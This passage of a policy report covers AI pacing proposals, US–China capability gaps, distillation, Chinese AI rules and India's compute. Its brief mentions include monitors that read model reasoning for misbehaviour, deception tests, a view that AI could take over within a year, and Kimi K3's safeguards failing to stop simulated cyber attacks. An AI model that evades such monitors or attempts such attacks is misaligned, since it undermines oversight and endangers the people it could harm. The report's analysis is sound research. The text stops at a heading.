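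OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters that week that he had discussed the need for pacing with White House officials and that OpenAI had helped shape the petition's wording. The support he and Musk gave Amodei in September was brief, and neither man endorsed the entire plan. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* reported that Musk's whole reply was "Dario is right".

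Hassabis had published his own proposal, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, on 14 July. He wants a standards body modelled on FINRA, the industry-funded organisation that polices American stockbrokers under government supervision. The body would set benchmark scores above which a model counts as frontier-class. Labs would at first submit such models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release, for tests of hacking ability, biological danger and deception. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them to enter the American market. If the danger became serious enough, the body could also coordinate a slowdown among the labs.

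Hassabis would apply the tests regardless of a model's country of origin, so they could cover Chinese models too. Failing them would stop a Chinese lab from selling a model in the United States, but not from developing it or offering it elsewhere. A coordinated slowdown would bind Chinese labs only if they joined. Hassabis hopes the American body will lead to shared international standards.

The idea quickly found support. Fortune (2026) listed Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Mustafa Suleyman among its backers. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, noted a report that within three days the White House was reviewing a similar proposal. Hassabis wanted the body to start work before the end of the year, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). The September accord instead lets each company choose its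 own auditor.

### A limit based on perplexity

Companies that agree to slow down together need a way to measure how far each has advanced. On 22 November Pachocki proposed log-perplexity, OpenAI's score for how well a model predicts text it has not seen. Lower is better, and a score of 0.69 means the model is, on average, as unsure as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

| Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token | Ability that OpenAI links to it |
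|---|---|---|
| 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| 0.91 (GPT-4) | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| 0.76 | 47% | Answers to open problems in mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | about 50% | Unknown |

Nobody predicted which ability would appear at which score. Pachocki expects more major abilities to appear in the last range of scores but does not know what they will be, and OpenAI may not be testing for them, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits, Warns Of Major Breakthroughs*. He therefore wants developers to agree on a limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not to cross it until they can understand and monitor AI better. One example he gives of the progress needed is a successor to the monitors that now read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. He named neither a first limit nor a date for it, according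 to Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI’s chief scientist Jakub Pachocki*.

The measure has known weaknesses, most of which Pachocki listed himself. It ignores gains from later training and longer reasoning, so a lab could stay within the limit and still improve its models considerably. Labs also test on different texts, as The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* explains, and divide text into tokens differently, which makes their scores hard to compare. Microsoft showed that labs can partly overcome this by testing its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's evaluation text, with the same tokens, and publishing a score of 0.819, as Zvi reported. But Microsoft agreed only to share its score, which is a much smaller commitment than accepting a limit.

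Pachocki acknowledged that publishing the scores shows competitors where OpenAI stands. A common limit would also require the strongest developers to accept it, including those that publish open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* raises the question of whether they will. The best open-weight models are Chinese, so the limit would eventually need Chinese support.

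### Calls for a full stop

On 10 August Senator Sanders, an independent from Vermont, wrote to Altman, Amodei and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg asking them to pause AI development immediately. According to IBTimes UK's *Keep Your Word*, he wanted development to stop until the companies had established stronger safeguards. *Sen. Bernie Sanders Calls for a Total Pause in All AI Development* (Bolt, 2026) presents the letter as a demand to halt everything.

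Sanders mainly argued that the companies had already promised to pause. Anthropic promised in 2023 to pause if its models outgrew its safety procedures, and in 2025 Meta and OpenAI made similar promises for models that reached a critical level of risk. Sanders argued that the summer's break-ins had brought the companies to that point, and he also cited a report that people had used AI to create new viruses. By this argument, a company's duty to stop depends on its own safeguards, whatever China does. The companies did not accept that they had to stop everything. That month, Anthropic maintained that its safeguards made a pause unnecessary, and OpenAI disclosed that it had already begun a partial halt.

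Sanders had warned that the Senate would act if the companies did not. On 3 September he suggested a ban on superintelligent AI (Walker, 2026, *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*). The Future of Life Institute had asked for something similar in 2025. The signatories of its statement included five Nobel laureates, religious leaders and politicians from both left and right, according to the AI Safety Newsletter.

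Some specialists also want AI development slowed. Paul Christiano, who helped develop the training of AI from human feedback, called in November for a pause until alignment and security are in a much better state. He thought that AI systems might be able to take over within six to 12 months, thezvi reported in *Quickly, There's No Time*. The AI Futures Project proposes slowing development to delay superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

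These proposals conflict with Amodei's belief that careful developers can make AI safe. In November he rejected a pause on the grounds that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the technology will bring great benefits, and that it can be built safely. He promised to stop if he came to doubt that it could be built safely. Mowshowitz, who thinks pacing is too weak, replied as thezvi that Amodei had not explained why he believed this or how he would notice if he was wrong. He also doubted that risk reports and audits would restrain a company determined to get around them. He asked Amodei to say whether he would want an indefinite pause if every relevant country joined. If he would, China is the real obstacle, but if he would not, his case against a pause has to rest on the technology's benefits and the possibility of building it safely.

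Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that superintelligence could destroy humanity, also thought the employees' petition was too soft. He argued that if engineers disagreed about whether a bridge had a small or an overwhelming chance of collapse, somebody would close it at once, and nobody would introduce it as a way to improve commutes. He thinks security measures will be useless against machines that keep improving themselves. Mowshowitz agreed that the petition was too soft but defended its vagueness as necessary to get so many signatures.

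Advocates of an international ban on superintelligence concede that it would end America's technological lead and deprive everyone of some useful inventions. They accept this because they consider the race more dangerous.

### Trump's objection and China's

Trump objects to slowing down almost entirely because of China. He called the push for government action part of a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China eclipse the United States, according to KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026).

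Amodei replies that the United States has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions, and that it has better ways to hold China back than rushing. He has backed three bills on chips, known as Match, AI Overwatch and Chip Security. He is stricter on chips than Trump, who has kept controls on the most advanced ones but has been willing to sell China Nvidia's H200. Both men agree that China must not catch up, but Trump relies more on American speed to prevent it, while Amodei relies more on keeping chips from China.

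The Chinese government took the plan as an attack. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, said that fearmongering and confrontation would only disrupt the global governance of AI. *Global Times*, a state-run newspaper, called Amodei's essay a "Cold War playbook". When American agencies accused Chinese labs of aggressive distillation, the commerce ministry replied that many AI companies use the technique and that the United States wanted a monopoly.

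China objects to the terms of a slowdown and is not defending unlimited speed. In the same week, its minister of state security, Chen Yixin, warned that powerful AI in hostile hands could threaten the country's infrastructure and political system. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute asked what cooperation on safety would look like if the United States also restricted China's computing power. In November Amodei welcomed a new hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, but he still wanted to maintain export controls. His position offers China some cooperation but leaves those controls, its main grievance, in place.

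Stefan Bauschard, who writes about AI and education, raises a different objection. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but finds the danger of a Chinese lead more asserted than shown. He asks how a small advantage in models would lead to military domination when factories, energy and alliances also matter. If AI became powerful enough to outweigh those, he asks why anyone should assume that the United States would still control it. Amodei's plan partly answers this, since he wants democracies to have a lead so that they can use some of it to work on control, but it doesn't establish how large a Chinese lead would have to be to be dangerous.

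### Would rules protect the largest companies?

Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the video start-up Argil, argues that rules written for labs with large legal teams would let those labs shape the rules and then shut others out. He adds that Amodei says a lot about controlling AI but doesn't address how to control the officials who would have the power to shut it down. A related suspicion is that Anthropic simply wants to protect its position. When the company called in June for an option to slow or pause development, Mint's *How artificial intelligence got better at building itself* suggested that any market leader would want its competitors to stop trying to catch up, though it judged Anthropic's leaders sincere.

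Hassabis would exempt all models below the frontier, including those from start-ups and universities, and give independent members a majority on the standards body's board. The exemption would spare small companies the cost of compliance. The proposal does less for a company that grows large enough to compete, because that company would then face tests that its established rivals had helped to design and pay for.

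Amodei has also opposed some things that a company seeking protection would want. He would let states pass stricter laws than the federal one, and he does not want compliance to shield companies from lawsuits. However, Anthropic's share prospectus told investors that the essay with his call for pacing did not bind the company, stating that the call "does not describe our own model development or release timelines". Anthropic still delayed a training run.

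### Would a slowdown give up too much?

Even people who want to slow down take seriously the objection that waiting would delay AI's benefits. Amodei, whose father died a few years before researchers found a cure for his disease, expects AI to cure most major diseases within five to ten years. An OpenAI employee known as viemccoy signed the petition but promised, for a similar reason, to fight a permanent pause. A lot of money is also at stake, since Axios put the share of the American stock market tied to AI at roughly 40%.

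Amodei replies that a paced industry can still achieve those benefits. This reply works for a delay of a year or two but is much weaker for a delay until 2040. Anyone who wants to wait that long has to argue that the risk is large enough to justify leaving many people without treatments that AI might have found.

### Where the sides disagree about the facts

Much of the disagreement depends on how far ahead the United States is. Amodei says American labs are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. A single 90-day wait that delayed the frontier by the full 90 days would use up half of a six-month lead, or a quarter of a 12-month one. The extra year or two that he hopes to gain would use up the whole lead in either case, unless China slowed down too. Mowshowitz believes the real lead is larger, especially because China might not push the frontier much further if it caught up.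 KPBS reports that Chinese models are already just as capable by some measures.

A lead also lasts longer if the follower lacks chips. Anthropic credits export controls with helping to give democracies a substantial lead in compute. But NDTV describes chip smuggling through Southeast Asia and Chinese companies that rent advanced American chips in data centres there. China is also building up its own chip industry and could retaliate by restricting rare earths, which American weapons makers need. *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026) reports that Anthropic itself warned in July that Chinese rivals were closing the gap quickly through distillation. If that is right, chip limits alone will not protect the lead that Amodei wants to use for safety work.

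The sides also disagree about whether rivals would slow down in return. Trump assumes China would use the time to get ahead. The employees who signed the petition think an agreement might change this, though most avoid predicting that China would accept one. American companies have not all held back either. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, although Hassabis supports pacing. OpenAI and Anthropic did not make their pauses conditional on a promise from anyone else, but no company has yet tried a long pause to see who would follow.

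## How far behind is China, and is it holding back?

Most measurements made in 2026 put the best Chinese models between four and nine months behind the best American ones. The lag is shorter in some kinds of programming and longer in mathematics and hacking. China strictly controls what AI services may tell the public, but no known rule limits how capable a model may become. Chinese developers released few flagship models between late July and late October 2026, and a lack of chips is a likelier reason than caution.

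### How to measure a lag

Epoch AI measures China's lag by finding how long before a Chinese model's release an American model first scored as high on Epoch AI's capability index. From 2023 to December 2025, it found an average lag of seven months, ranging from four to 14.

CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, got a similar result from its own tests. In April it put DeepSeek V4 Pro, the best Chinese model it had evaluated, about eight months behind. According to Digital Today (2026), CAISI used nine benchmarks in five areas, and the model performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released the previous August.

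On 16 July, Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which seemed to make these figures obsolete. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that K3 had beaten Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at front-end coding (building the part of a website that users see). Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, published a report titled "China has caught up in frontier AI", according to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S.*

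Other tests produced very different results. An analyst known as scaling01 compared K3 with American models on two indexes in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026). Government evaluators from UK AISI and CAISI tested K3's hacking ability in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

| Test of Kimi K3, July 2026 | Result |
|---|---|
| Front-end coding | Ahead of the best American models |
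| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | About 1.5 months behind |
| Epoch Capabilities Index (preliminary score) | 4.4 to 5.3 months behind |
| FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics | Behind GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old |
| Simulated attack on a company network | 17 of 32 steps on average, against 28.5 for the best American models |
| Running an attacker's code through 41 known flaws in Chrome's software | No successes, against an average of 20 |

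On Epoch's index, K3 scored between GPT-5.3 Codex, released on 5 February, and GPT-5.4 Pro, released on 5 March, which puts it 4.4 to 5.3 months behind. The Artificial Analysis index gives a shorter lag, largely because 58% of it is agent tasks and short programming problems, which K3 is good at. scaling01 considers that index a good guide to everyday usefulness but a poor one to general ability. Moonshot's own list of 35 benchmarks was also selective, with no tests of hacking, biology or very long texts, yet K3 beat Fable 5 on only 12 of them.

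These lags all measure how long ago the United States was at China's current level. Anyone deciding whether America can safely slow down needs to know instead how long China would take to reach today's American level. Suppose both countries improve by 14 points a year and the United States is 7 points ahead. China is then six months behind by either measure. If an American lab suddenly releases a model that is 7 points better, the United States was still at China's level only six months ago, but China now needs a year to make up 14 points.

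Claude Mythos Preview launched in April 2026, and scaling01 expected Chinese models to match it in March 2027. That is a lag of 11 months, with a 90% range of roughly nine to 14 months. The forecast assumes that past trends will continue, so it would be wrong if Chinese labs lost access to chips or found a better method.

Some widely quoted figures for the gap are percentages, which do not translate into time. Stanford University's 2026 *AI Index Report* put the gap between the top American and Chinese models at 2.7%, Caixin Global (2026) reported. In October, Bloomberg Intelligence found a gap of 3% on a benchmark called LiveBench, down from 15% earlier in the year, according to Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%*. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 and an Anthropic model scored 83.4. A gap of two points may represent a few weeks of progress or many months, depending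 on how hard the remaining questions are.

### The standing of Kimi, DeepSeek and Qwen

Moonshot released its latest flagship model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, on 24 October. It ranked fourth in the world on the Artificial Analysis index, according to She Zongming's Chinese-language commentary *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (2026). Once its weights were public, She Zongming reported, closed models' lead over open-weight ones would shrink from 12 points to three. On a test of programming through the command line, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 65.7, just below Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4.

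In November the same index scored K3.1 Pro at 47 and Claude Fable 5.2 at 65, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. The gap had grown from three points to 18 within weeks. Anthropic had released a better model. Artificial Analysis had also changed its method and added tests on which Chinese models did slightly worse, including one of how often a model makes things up. Moonshot's model had not become less capable, so the gap widened more because of the index and the American competition than because of China.

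K3.1 Pro was still the best open-weight model in November. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash is a cheaper, faster type of model than a flagship. Alibaba keeps the weights of its new Qwen 4 private, and Tom's Hardware reports that users seem less impressed with it than with earlier versions. Tom's Hardware also cites an Epoch AI comparison that put GLM 5.3, from the Beijing firm Zhipu AI, six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5 but did not include the stronger Fable 5.2.

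Estimates for open-weight models, the best of which are Chinese, were somewhat lower earlier in the year. Epoch AI put their average lag behind closed models at four months between January and May. Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, also estimated four months in September, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Britain's AI Security Institute had estimated four to seven months, down from six to ten at the start of 2025, according to The Decoder.

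All of these comparisons use released models, so they probably understate the American lead. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds about two months to the lead because OpenAI and Anthropic often keep their best models internal for months, while Chinese labs tend to release theirs quickly. The two-month figure is one writer's estimate, but it is plausible that the lead is larger than released models suggest, since Anthropic had finished three unreleased models by October.

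Trump put the American lead much higher in September, at "a year, even a year and a half", according to Fakti.bg's *US and China enter new phase of AI battle*. That is about twice Epoch's average, although the lower end is within scaling01's forward-looking range. Amodei's six to 12 months is closer to the measurements. According to gentic.news, he has also predicted that China would match Mythos within 12 months, which agrees well with scaling01's forecast. PolitiFact's *Is the U.S. ‘leading China by a lot’ in AI?* reports that Demis Hassabis estimated six months in January, and that Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, another think tank, estimated six to 18 months for a Chinese company to match a new American model.

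One can therefore reasonably say that China is a few weeks behind in ordinary programming and about a year away from having a model like the best unreleased American one. For general ability, the best single estimate of the gap for late 2026 is probably six to nine months, the figure the technology writer Dan Wang gave in November in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*.

### What helps China keep up

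China's best-known advantages are its scientists, its electricity and its data. Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research institute GovAI, argues that all three matter less than Americans fear. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* reports that of 100 Chinese-born AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025. Well-known researchers have returned to lead work at Moonshot and Tencent, but Chinese labs pay roughly an eighth as much as American labs and have fewer chips for experiments. At the end of 2025, DeepSeek had about a twentieth as many staff as Anthropic.

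China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, which helps it run less efficient chips. But industry uses almost two-thirds of that electricity, and more power cannot make up for a lack of chips. Labs in both countries train on largely the same internet data, only about 1.1% of which is in Chinese. Recent gains have come more from specialised training tasks, some of which Chinese labs still buy abroad.

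State money and open-weight models also help China. NDTV reports that Xi Jinping is spending heavily to make the country self-sufficient in everything AI needs, from chips to software. Chinese labs' open-weight models accounted for 41% of downloads on Hugging Face in 2025, more than American models, according to Fortune figures quoted by Kumari (2026) in *AI slow down*. Chinese models can handle about 75% of engineering tasks at a fifth of the American price, by one company's count.

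Low prices attract users but bring in little money for the next training run. China has more than 1,100 language models, and Mint reports that Bloomberg Intelligence expects the price war among their developers to keep the industry unprofitable until 2030. American labs earn much more, and they can study any method a Chinese lab publishes.

Compute is the main limit on Chinese labs. Wang puts American capacity at about seven times China's. ChinaTalk cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress that the top American labs have about 16 times as much compute as Chinese labs, counting the chips that Chinese labs rent abroad. The institute calculated from how capabilities have grown with compute in the past that this advantage alone should put American labs about 13 months ahead. The measured lag is about half that, so something must be helping Chinese labs narrow the gap.

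### Distillation

The institute's explanation is distillation, which it estimates saves Chinese labs about 6.5 months. To distil a closed model, a company sends it many requests, often through accounts that hide who is asking. Programming skill is especially easy to copy this way. Even when an American lab hides its model's reasoning, customers can still see the files the model edits and the commands it runs. The copying lab can then test whether the resulting code works and reward its own model for code that does.

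The strongest evidence of distillation comes from Anthropic's usage records. In February, the company reported 16 million exchanges by Chinese labs, about 13 million of them by MiniMax, a Shanghai developer. In September, it accused Alibaba of a campaign of 151 million exchanges aimed at software engineering and long tasks, and Xiaomi of collecting its customers' coding sessions. OpenAI has published its own report on distillation. According to She Zongming, the FBI, the National Security Agency and the US cyber security agency CISA have also acted against distillation.

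In July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced an investigation. When reporters asked Trump whether China was stealing American technology, he replied that "they're looking at us, and we're looking at them" (IANS, *US ahead of China in AI*, 2026). NDTV noted that by mid-September his administration had not sanctioned any Chinese company for distillation.

Moonshot denies that K3 owes its gains to distillation. A company representative attributed them to original design work, including a new training algorithm and forms of attention, the mechanism by which a model relates the words in a text to one another, that need less computation. The claim of original design work is plausible, but it doesn't rule out distillation, because a lab can design its own model and also train it on a competitor's answers.

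She Zongming argues more convincingly that Chinese labs can do more than copy, because K3.1 Pro improved even though American labs had strengthened their defences before it came out. But Moonshot could have used data from before the new defences, which Anthropic described only in October, the month of the release. Anthropic's early evidence suggests that the defences cut the data available to copiers by 90% to 99%, though Anthropic expects some people to find ways around them. Resellers in China already offer access to Claude through foreign accounts, and some sell their customers' conversations as training data.

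Anthropic's records can show how much Chinese labs used its models, but not how much the labs' own models improved as a result. The 6.5-month figure also depends heavily on the compute estimate. If 16 times as much compute is worth 13 months, and each doubling is worth the same, one doubling is worth 3.25 months (13 ÷ 4). With Wang's seven-fold advantage, the expected lead would be only about nine months, and distillation would have to explain two or three months instead of six. The institute's ratio suits this calculation better because it compares labs rather than whole countries, as Wang's does, but the example shows how uncertain the result is.

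Chinese labs can also save time by waiting until a method has been shown to work in America, or by buying training tasks for a fraction of what the first customers paid. ChinaTalk estimates that without any of this help China would be 13 to 14 months behind. If the new defences hold, the lag should grow over the next few releases, and Tom's Hardware suggests it could reach nine months.

### What AI may say in China

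China began regulating generative AI earlier than most Western countries. Its main rules took effect in August 2023 and apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. Providers must uphold "core socialist values" and prevent content that could, for example, encourage people to overthrow the state. If a service could influence public opinion, the provider must also carry out a security assessment and register with the authorities.

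Under a Chinese technical standard from February 2024, providers test their models with a bank of at least 2,000 questions. A model must refuse at least 95% of the test questions it should not answer and no more than 5% of those it should, so a company can't pass by making its model avoid politics altogether. Since September 2025, providers have also had to label AI-generated text, images, sound and video, both visibly and in the file's metadata.

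These rules can delay a product, and they also affect how models behave abroad. When CAISI evaluated DeepSeek's models in 2025, it listed censorship among the risks to foreign users. But like the European rules, the Chinese ones mainly control access to a market. The 2023 rules do not cover organisations that develop models without offering them to the public in China, so a lab can train as powerful a model as its chips allow and use it internally without passing the content test.

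### How capable AI may become

Chinese leaders have repeatedly called for human control of AI. Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 said AI should always remain under human control. In November 2024, he and President Biden agreed that people, not AI, should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. At a Communist Party leadership meeting in April 2025, Xi said AI brought unprecedented risks as well as opportunities, and he asked for systems to warn of danger and respond to emergencies.

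China has also built institutions for AI safety. In December 2024, 17 companies, including DeepSeek, signed voluntary commitments to test their models for dangers and invest in safety research. The China AI Safety and Development Association, founded in February 2025, brings together research institutions and represents China in talks with foreign safety institutes. In July 2025, the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing safety organisation, published a framework with "red lines" that models should not cross. Official guidance updated that September lists loss of human control among the risks of AI.

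None of these measures forces a company to stop training. The closest Western equivalents are the White House accord and the companies' own safety plans, which are also voluntary.

China's government wants people to use AI as widely as possible. Its "AI Plus" programme, announced in August 2025, aims for AI devices and agents to reach more than 70% use by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030 in six priority areas, including science, industry and public services. Qian warns against mistaking such official ambitions for achievements, but they do show the direction of policy. Spreading existing AI need not speed up frontier research, though it does give developers customers and political support.

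Many Chinese experts also see less need to limit capabilities. According to New York Times reporting summarised by Fakti.bg, they doubt that AI could overpower the state, which could cut off its electricity or internet connection and find the people responsible. They worry more about criminals using AI to write malicious code or make biological weapons. Fear of misuse is still a reason for a state to restrict a model's abilities, especially if anyone can download it.

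Kimi K3 is a useful test of whether China is holding back. Moonshot planned to publish the weights 11 days after launch, and nobody can recall weights once people have downloaded them. UK AISI and CAISI found that K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop cyber attacks. In one of ten attempts, it completed an entire simulated attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. The network had no active defenders, so K3 might do worse against a real company. In the United States, concern about similar abilities had kept two Anthropic models off the market for weeks that summer.

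Chinese developers seemed to slow down after K3. From late July until K3.1 Pro in October, they released fast, cheap models but no new flagships, according to She Zongming. There is no sign that anyone ordered the slowdown or that safety was the reason for it. Zhipu reportedly delayed its releases because it had less access to advanced chips, after the United States tightened the rules for data centres that rent them to Chinese customers. The new defences against distillation may also have contributed.

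In September, China's foreign ministry dismissed American calls for a slowdown as fearmongering, but it did not say whether China would accept a slowdown on other terms. *Global Times* also described the calls as an attempt to exclude China from global AI governance, according to the blogger Alberto. Later that month, China and the United States agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

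Some prominent Chinese scientists want AI capabilities restrained. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences signed the 2023 letter calling for a pause. Andrew Yao, who won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, signed the 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence. In March 2024, Yao, Zeng and other Chinese experts met Western colleagues in Beijing and agreed on red lines, including that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. That would restrict recursive self-improvement, which Amodei now wants to slow by law. The Chinese government, like Western governments, has not imposed the limits these scientists want.

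## Where does India stand in AI, and would it gain if others slowed?

India would not take the lead in frontier AI if Western companies slowed. Pretraining its largest home-grown language model took at most about 1.5% of the compute used for Grok 4, an American model from 2025, and Chinese labs are also far ahead of India. India could gain by using existing AI more widely, as long as foreign companies keep selling it models and chips.

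### The largest Indian models

Sarvam AI, a start-up in Bengaluru, released its flagship model, Sarvam 105B, in February 2026. It has 105 billion parameters and was trained on 12 trillion tokens. Sarvam trained it from scratch in India on government-subsidised chips, as the company's *Open-Sourcing Sarvam 30B and 105B* describes. The company published scores for its model and several larger foreign ones.

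| Test | Sarvam 105B | DeepSeek R1 (May 2025) | OpenAI o4-mini | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2025) | 88.3 | 87.5 | 92.7 | 70.5 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 78.7 | 81.0 | 81.4 | 75.4 |
| Research on the web (BrowseComp) | 49.5 | 3.2 | 28.3 | 14.7 |
| Repairing real software (SWE-bench Verified) | 45.0 | 57.6 | 68.1 | 66.6 |

These are good results for a small developer, but the foreign models were already at least nine months old, and neither o4-mini nor Sonnet 4 was its maker's strongest model even at release. Sarvam 105B was also clearly behind in programming, the skill that matters most for automating AI research.

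Sarvam 105B's main strength is Indian languages. Sarvam, the company that built it, translated 110 questions into 22 of them and had Google's Gemini 3 compare the model's answers with those of other models. Sarvam 105B won about 90% of the comparisons. The company designed this test itself, but the advantage is plausible, since only about 1% of the data behind Western models is in Indian languages, according to Outlook Business' *Tokens, Talent and Sarvam AI's Big Fight to Build a Frontier LLM*.

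Other Indian models are smaller. BharatGen, a government-funded consortium led by the engineering institute IIT Bombay, has built Param2, which has 17 billion parameters but uses only 2.4 billion for each token, according to *Agaram 2.5B* (2026), a paper on a Tamil model. In November 2026 the government presented EKA-1, a 26-billion-parameter model for mathematics and programming, and two much smaller models. Financial Express' *Inside India’s Rs 10,372 crore AI push to reduce Silicon Valley reliance* (2026) reports that officials see them as useful for specialised work on closed networks.

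Sarvam is preparing a model with a trillion parameters, and BharatGen is working on one of the same size. Sarvam expects to spend $150–200 million on its model and release it in February 2027, according to Mint's *Sarvam’s trillion-parameter model to cost $150-200 million, says co-founder Pratyush Kumar* (2026). That date looks tight, because in October the company was still setting up the chips, and it expects training to take three to four months after that.

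### India's compute against one frontier training run

The rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token gives an upper limit for the pretraining of Sarvam 105B:

6 × (105 × 10⁹) × (12 × 10¹²) ≈ 7.6 × 10²⁴ operations.

The true figure is lower, because the model uses only some of its parameters for each token. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, at least 66 times as many. The compute used in frontier training runs has grown about fivefold a year, so the newest runs probably use even more.

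India does have enough chips for a bigger run. By June 2026 the IndiaAI Mission, the government's main AI programme, had made more than 45,000 GPUs (the chips that do most AI work) available to start-ups and researchers. Suppose that all of them were Nvidia H100s, a common chip for training, and that each did 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a reasonable rate for a large training run. Repeating Grok 4's training would then take

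(5 × 10²⁶) ÷ (45,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 2.8 × 10⁷ seconds,

or about 320 days, with no chips left for anybody else. In practice it would be harder. Fourteen companies supply the pool with chips from Nvidia, Intel, AMD, Amazon and Google, according to Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026), and a training run needs thousands of similar chips with fast connections between them.

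American labs have far more computing power. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI alone used the equivalent of 1.74 million H100s at the end of 2025, about 39 times India's public pool. The Indian Express' *India’s GPU capacity may triple to 100,000 by 2026-end* (2026) reports that the head of the IndiaAI Mission hoped in February to reach 100,000 GPUs by the end of 2026. By Epoch AI's figures, that would only equal Colossus 1, a single American data centre, as it stood in September 2024.

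Many of India's chips are idle. Rhodium Group's *Hyperscaler Heaven?* (2026), a study of India's data centres, describes the country's compute as severely underused, and Financial Express quotes its estimate that nearly 80% of the GPUs are unused despite the subsidy. The government's figures are consistent with this. By the end of July it had granted 237 projects a total of 9.3 million GPU-hours, which 45,000 GPUs could supply in less than nine days. Yet Business Standard's *Artificial intelligence's next big bottleneck in India is a very small chip* (2026) reports that Indian developers are struggling to get chips, memory and power. Both can be true if the idle chips are too old or too scattered for the work developers want to do. Few Indian start-ups train models, and most build applications on foreign cloud services.

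### Money and talent

The government approved the IndiaAI Mission in March 2024 with ₹103.7 billion (about $1.2 billion) over five years. Nearly half is for compute, and 0.2% is for the programme on safe and trusted AI. Spending has been slow. The mission spent ₹0.19 billion in its first financial year. The government then cut the second year's budget from ₹20 billion to ₹8 billion and allotted ₹10 billion for the third. Even if the mission spends both of those budgets in full, it will have used less than a fifth of its five-year funding after three years.

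Private money is also scarce. Financial Express reported that Indian AI start-ups raised $1.3 billion in 2025. In 2026, Sarvam received $345 million of the $399 million that went to start-ups working on AI for Indian languages, according to *Sarvam Secures 87% of Indic AI Funding in 2026, Tracxn Reports* (Das, 2026). Epoch AI expects OpenAI alone to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026. At that rate, the cost of Sarvam's next model would pay for roughly a day and a half of OpenAI's computing.

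India has many software engineers. Foreign companies employ about 2.36 million people in technology and operations centres there, according to CNA's *‘Neither feasible nor desirable’*. Stanford University ranked India third in the world for the vitality of its AI sector in November 2025, and Indians are the second-largest group of contributors to AI projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. But most of this work applies AI that others have built. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), in a paper on India's strategy, named talent, data and research as the missing pieces and called for a competitiveness policy alongside the existing "AI for All" policy. Indian-born executives run Microsoft and Google, but those companies' AI models do not count as Indian. Many Indian specialists also work abroad, where salaries are higher and labs have more chips.

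### A policy of wide use

India's official guidance favors moving quickly on AI. The governance guidelines that the IT ministry published in November 2025 proposed no separate AI law and relied mainly on existing ones. One of their seven principles is "Innovation over Restraint", meaning that, other things being equal, responsible innovation should take priority over caution. The guidelines also recommended a national database of AI incidents and a role for India's AI Safety Institute in testing. The economist Shruti Rajagopalan, in *India's AI Wedding Buffet*, called Indian regulation "surprisingly light-touch and sensible".

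The same preference shaped the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026. Britain had called the first meeting in this series, in 2023, an AI Safety Summit. India emphasized what AI could do for farming, health and education, especially in poorer countries. The summit's declaration was voluntary and set no limit on frontier training. One of the main results was the Global AI Impact Commons, a platform meant to help countries copy each other's successful uses of AI. Singh et al. ask in *For People, Planet, and Progress* whether countries will use it or neglect it, as they have many other international projects.

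In September, India hosted a summit of the BRICS countries, which include China and Russia, around the time Dario Amodei called for pacing AI development. According to Mithun MK (2026), in *BRICS missed the AI labs slow down warning. India should not*, the summit's declaration also dealt with access, safety and skills without restraining frontier development.

### What Indians said about slowing down

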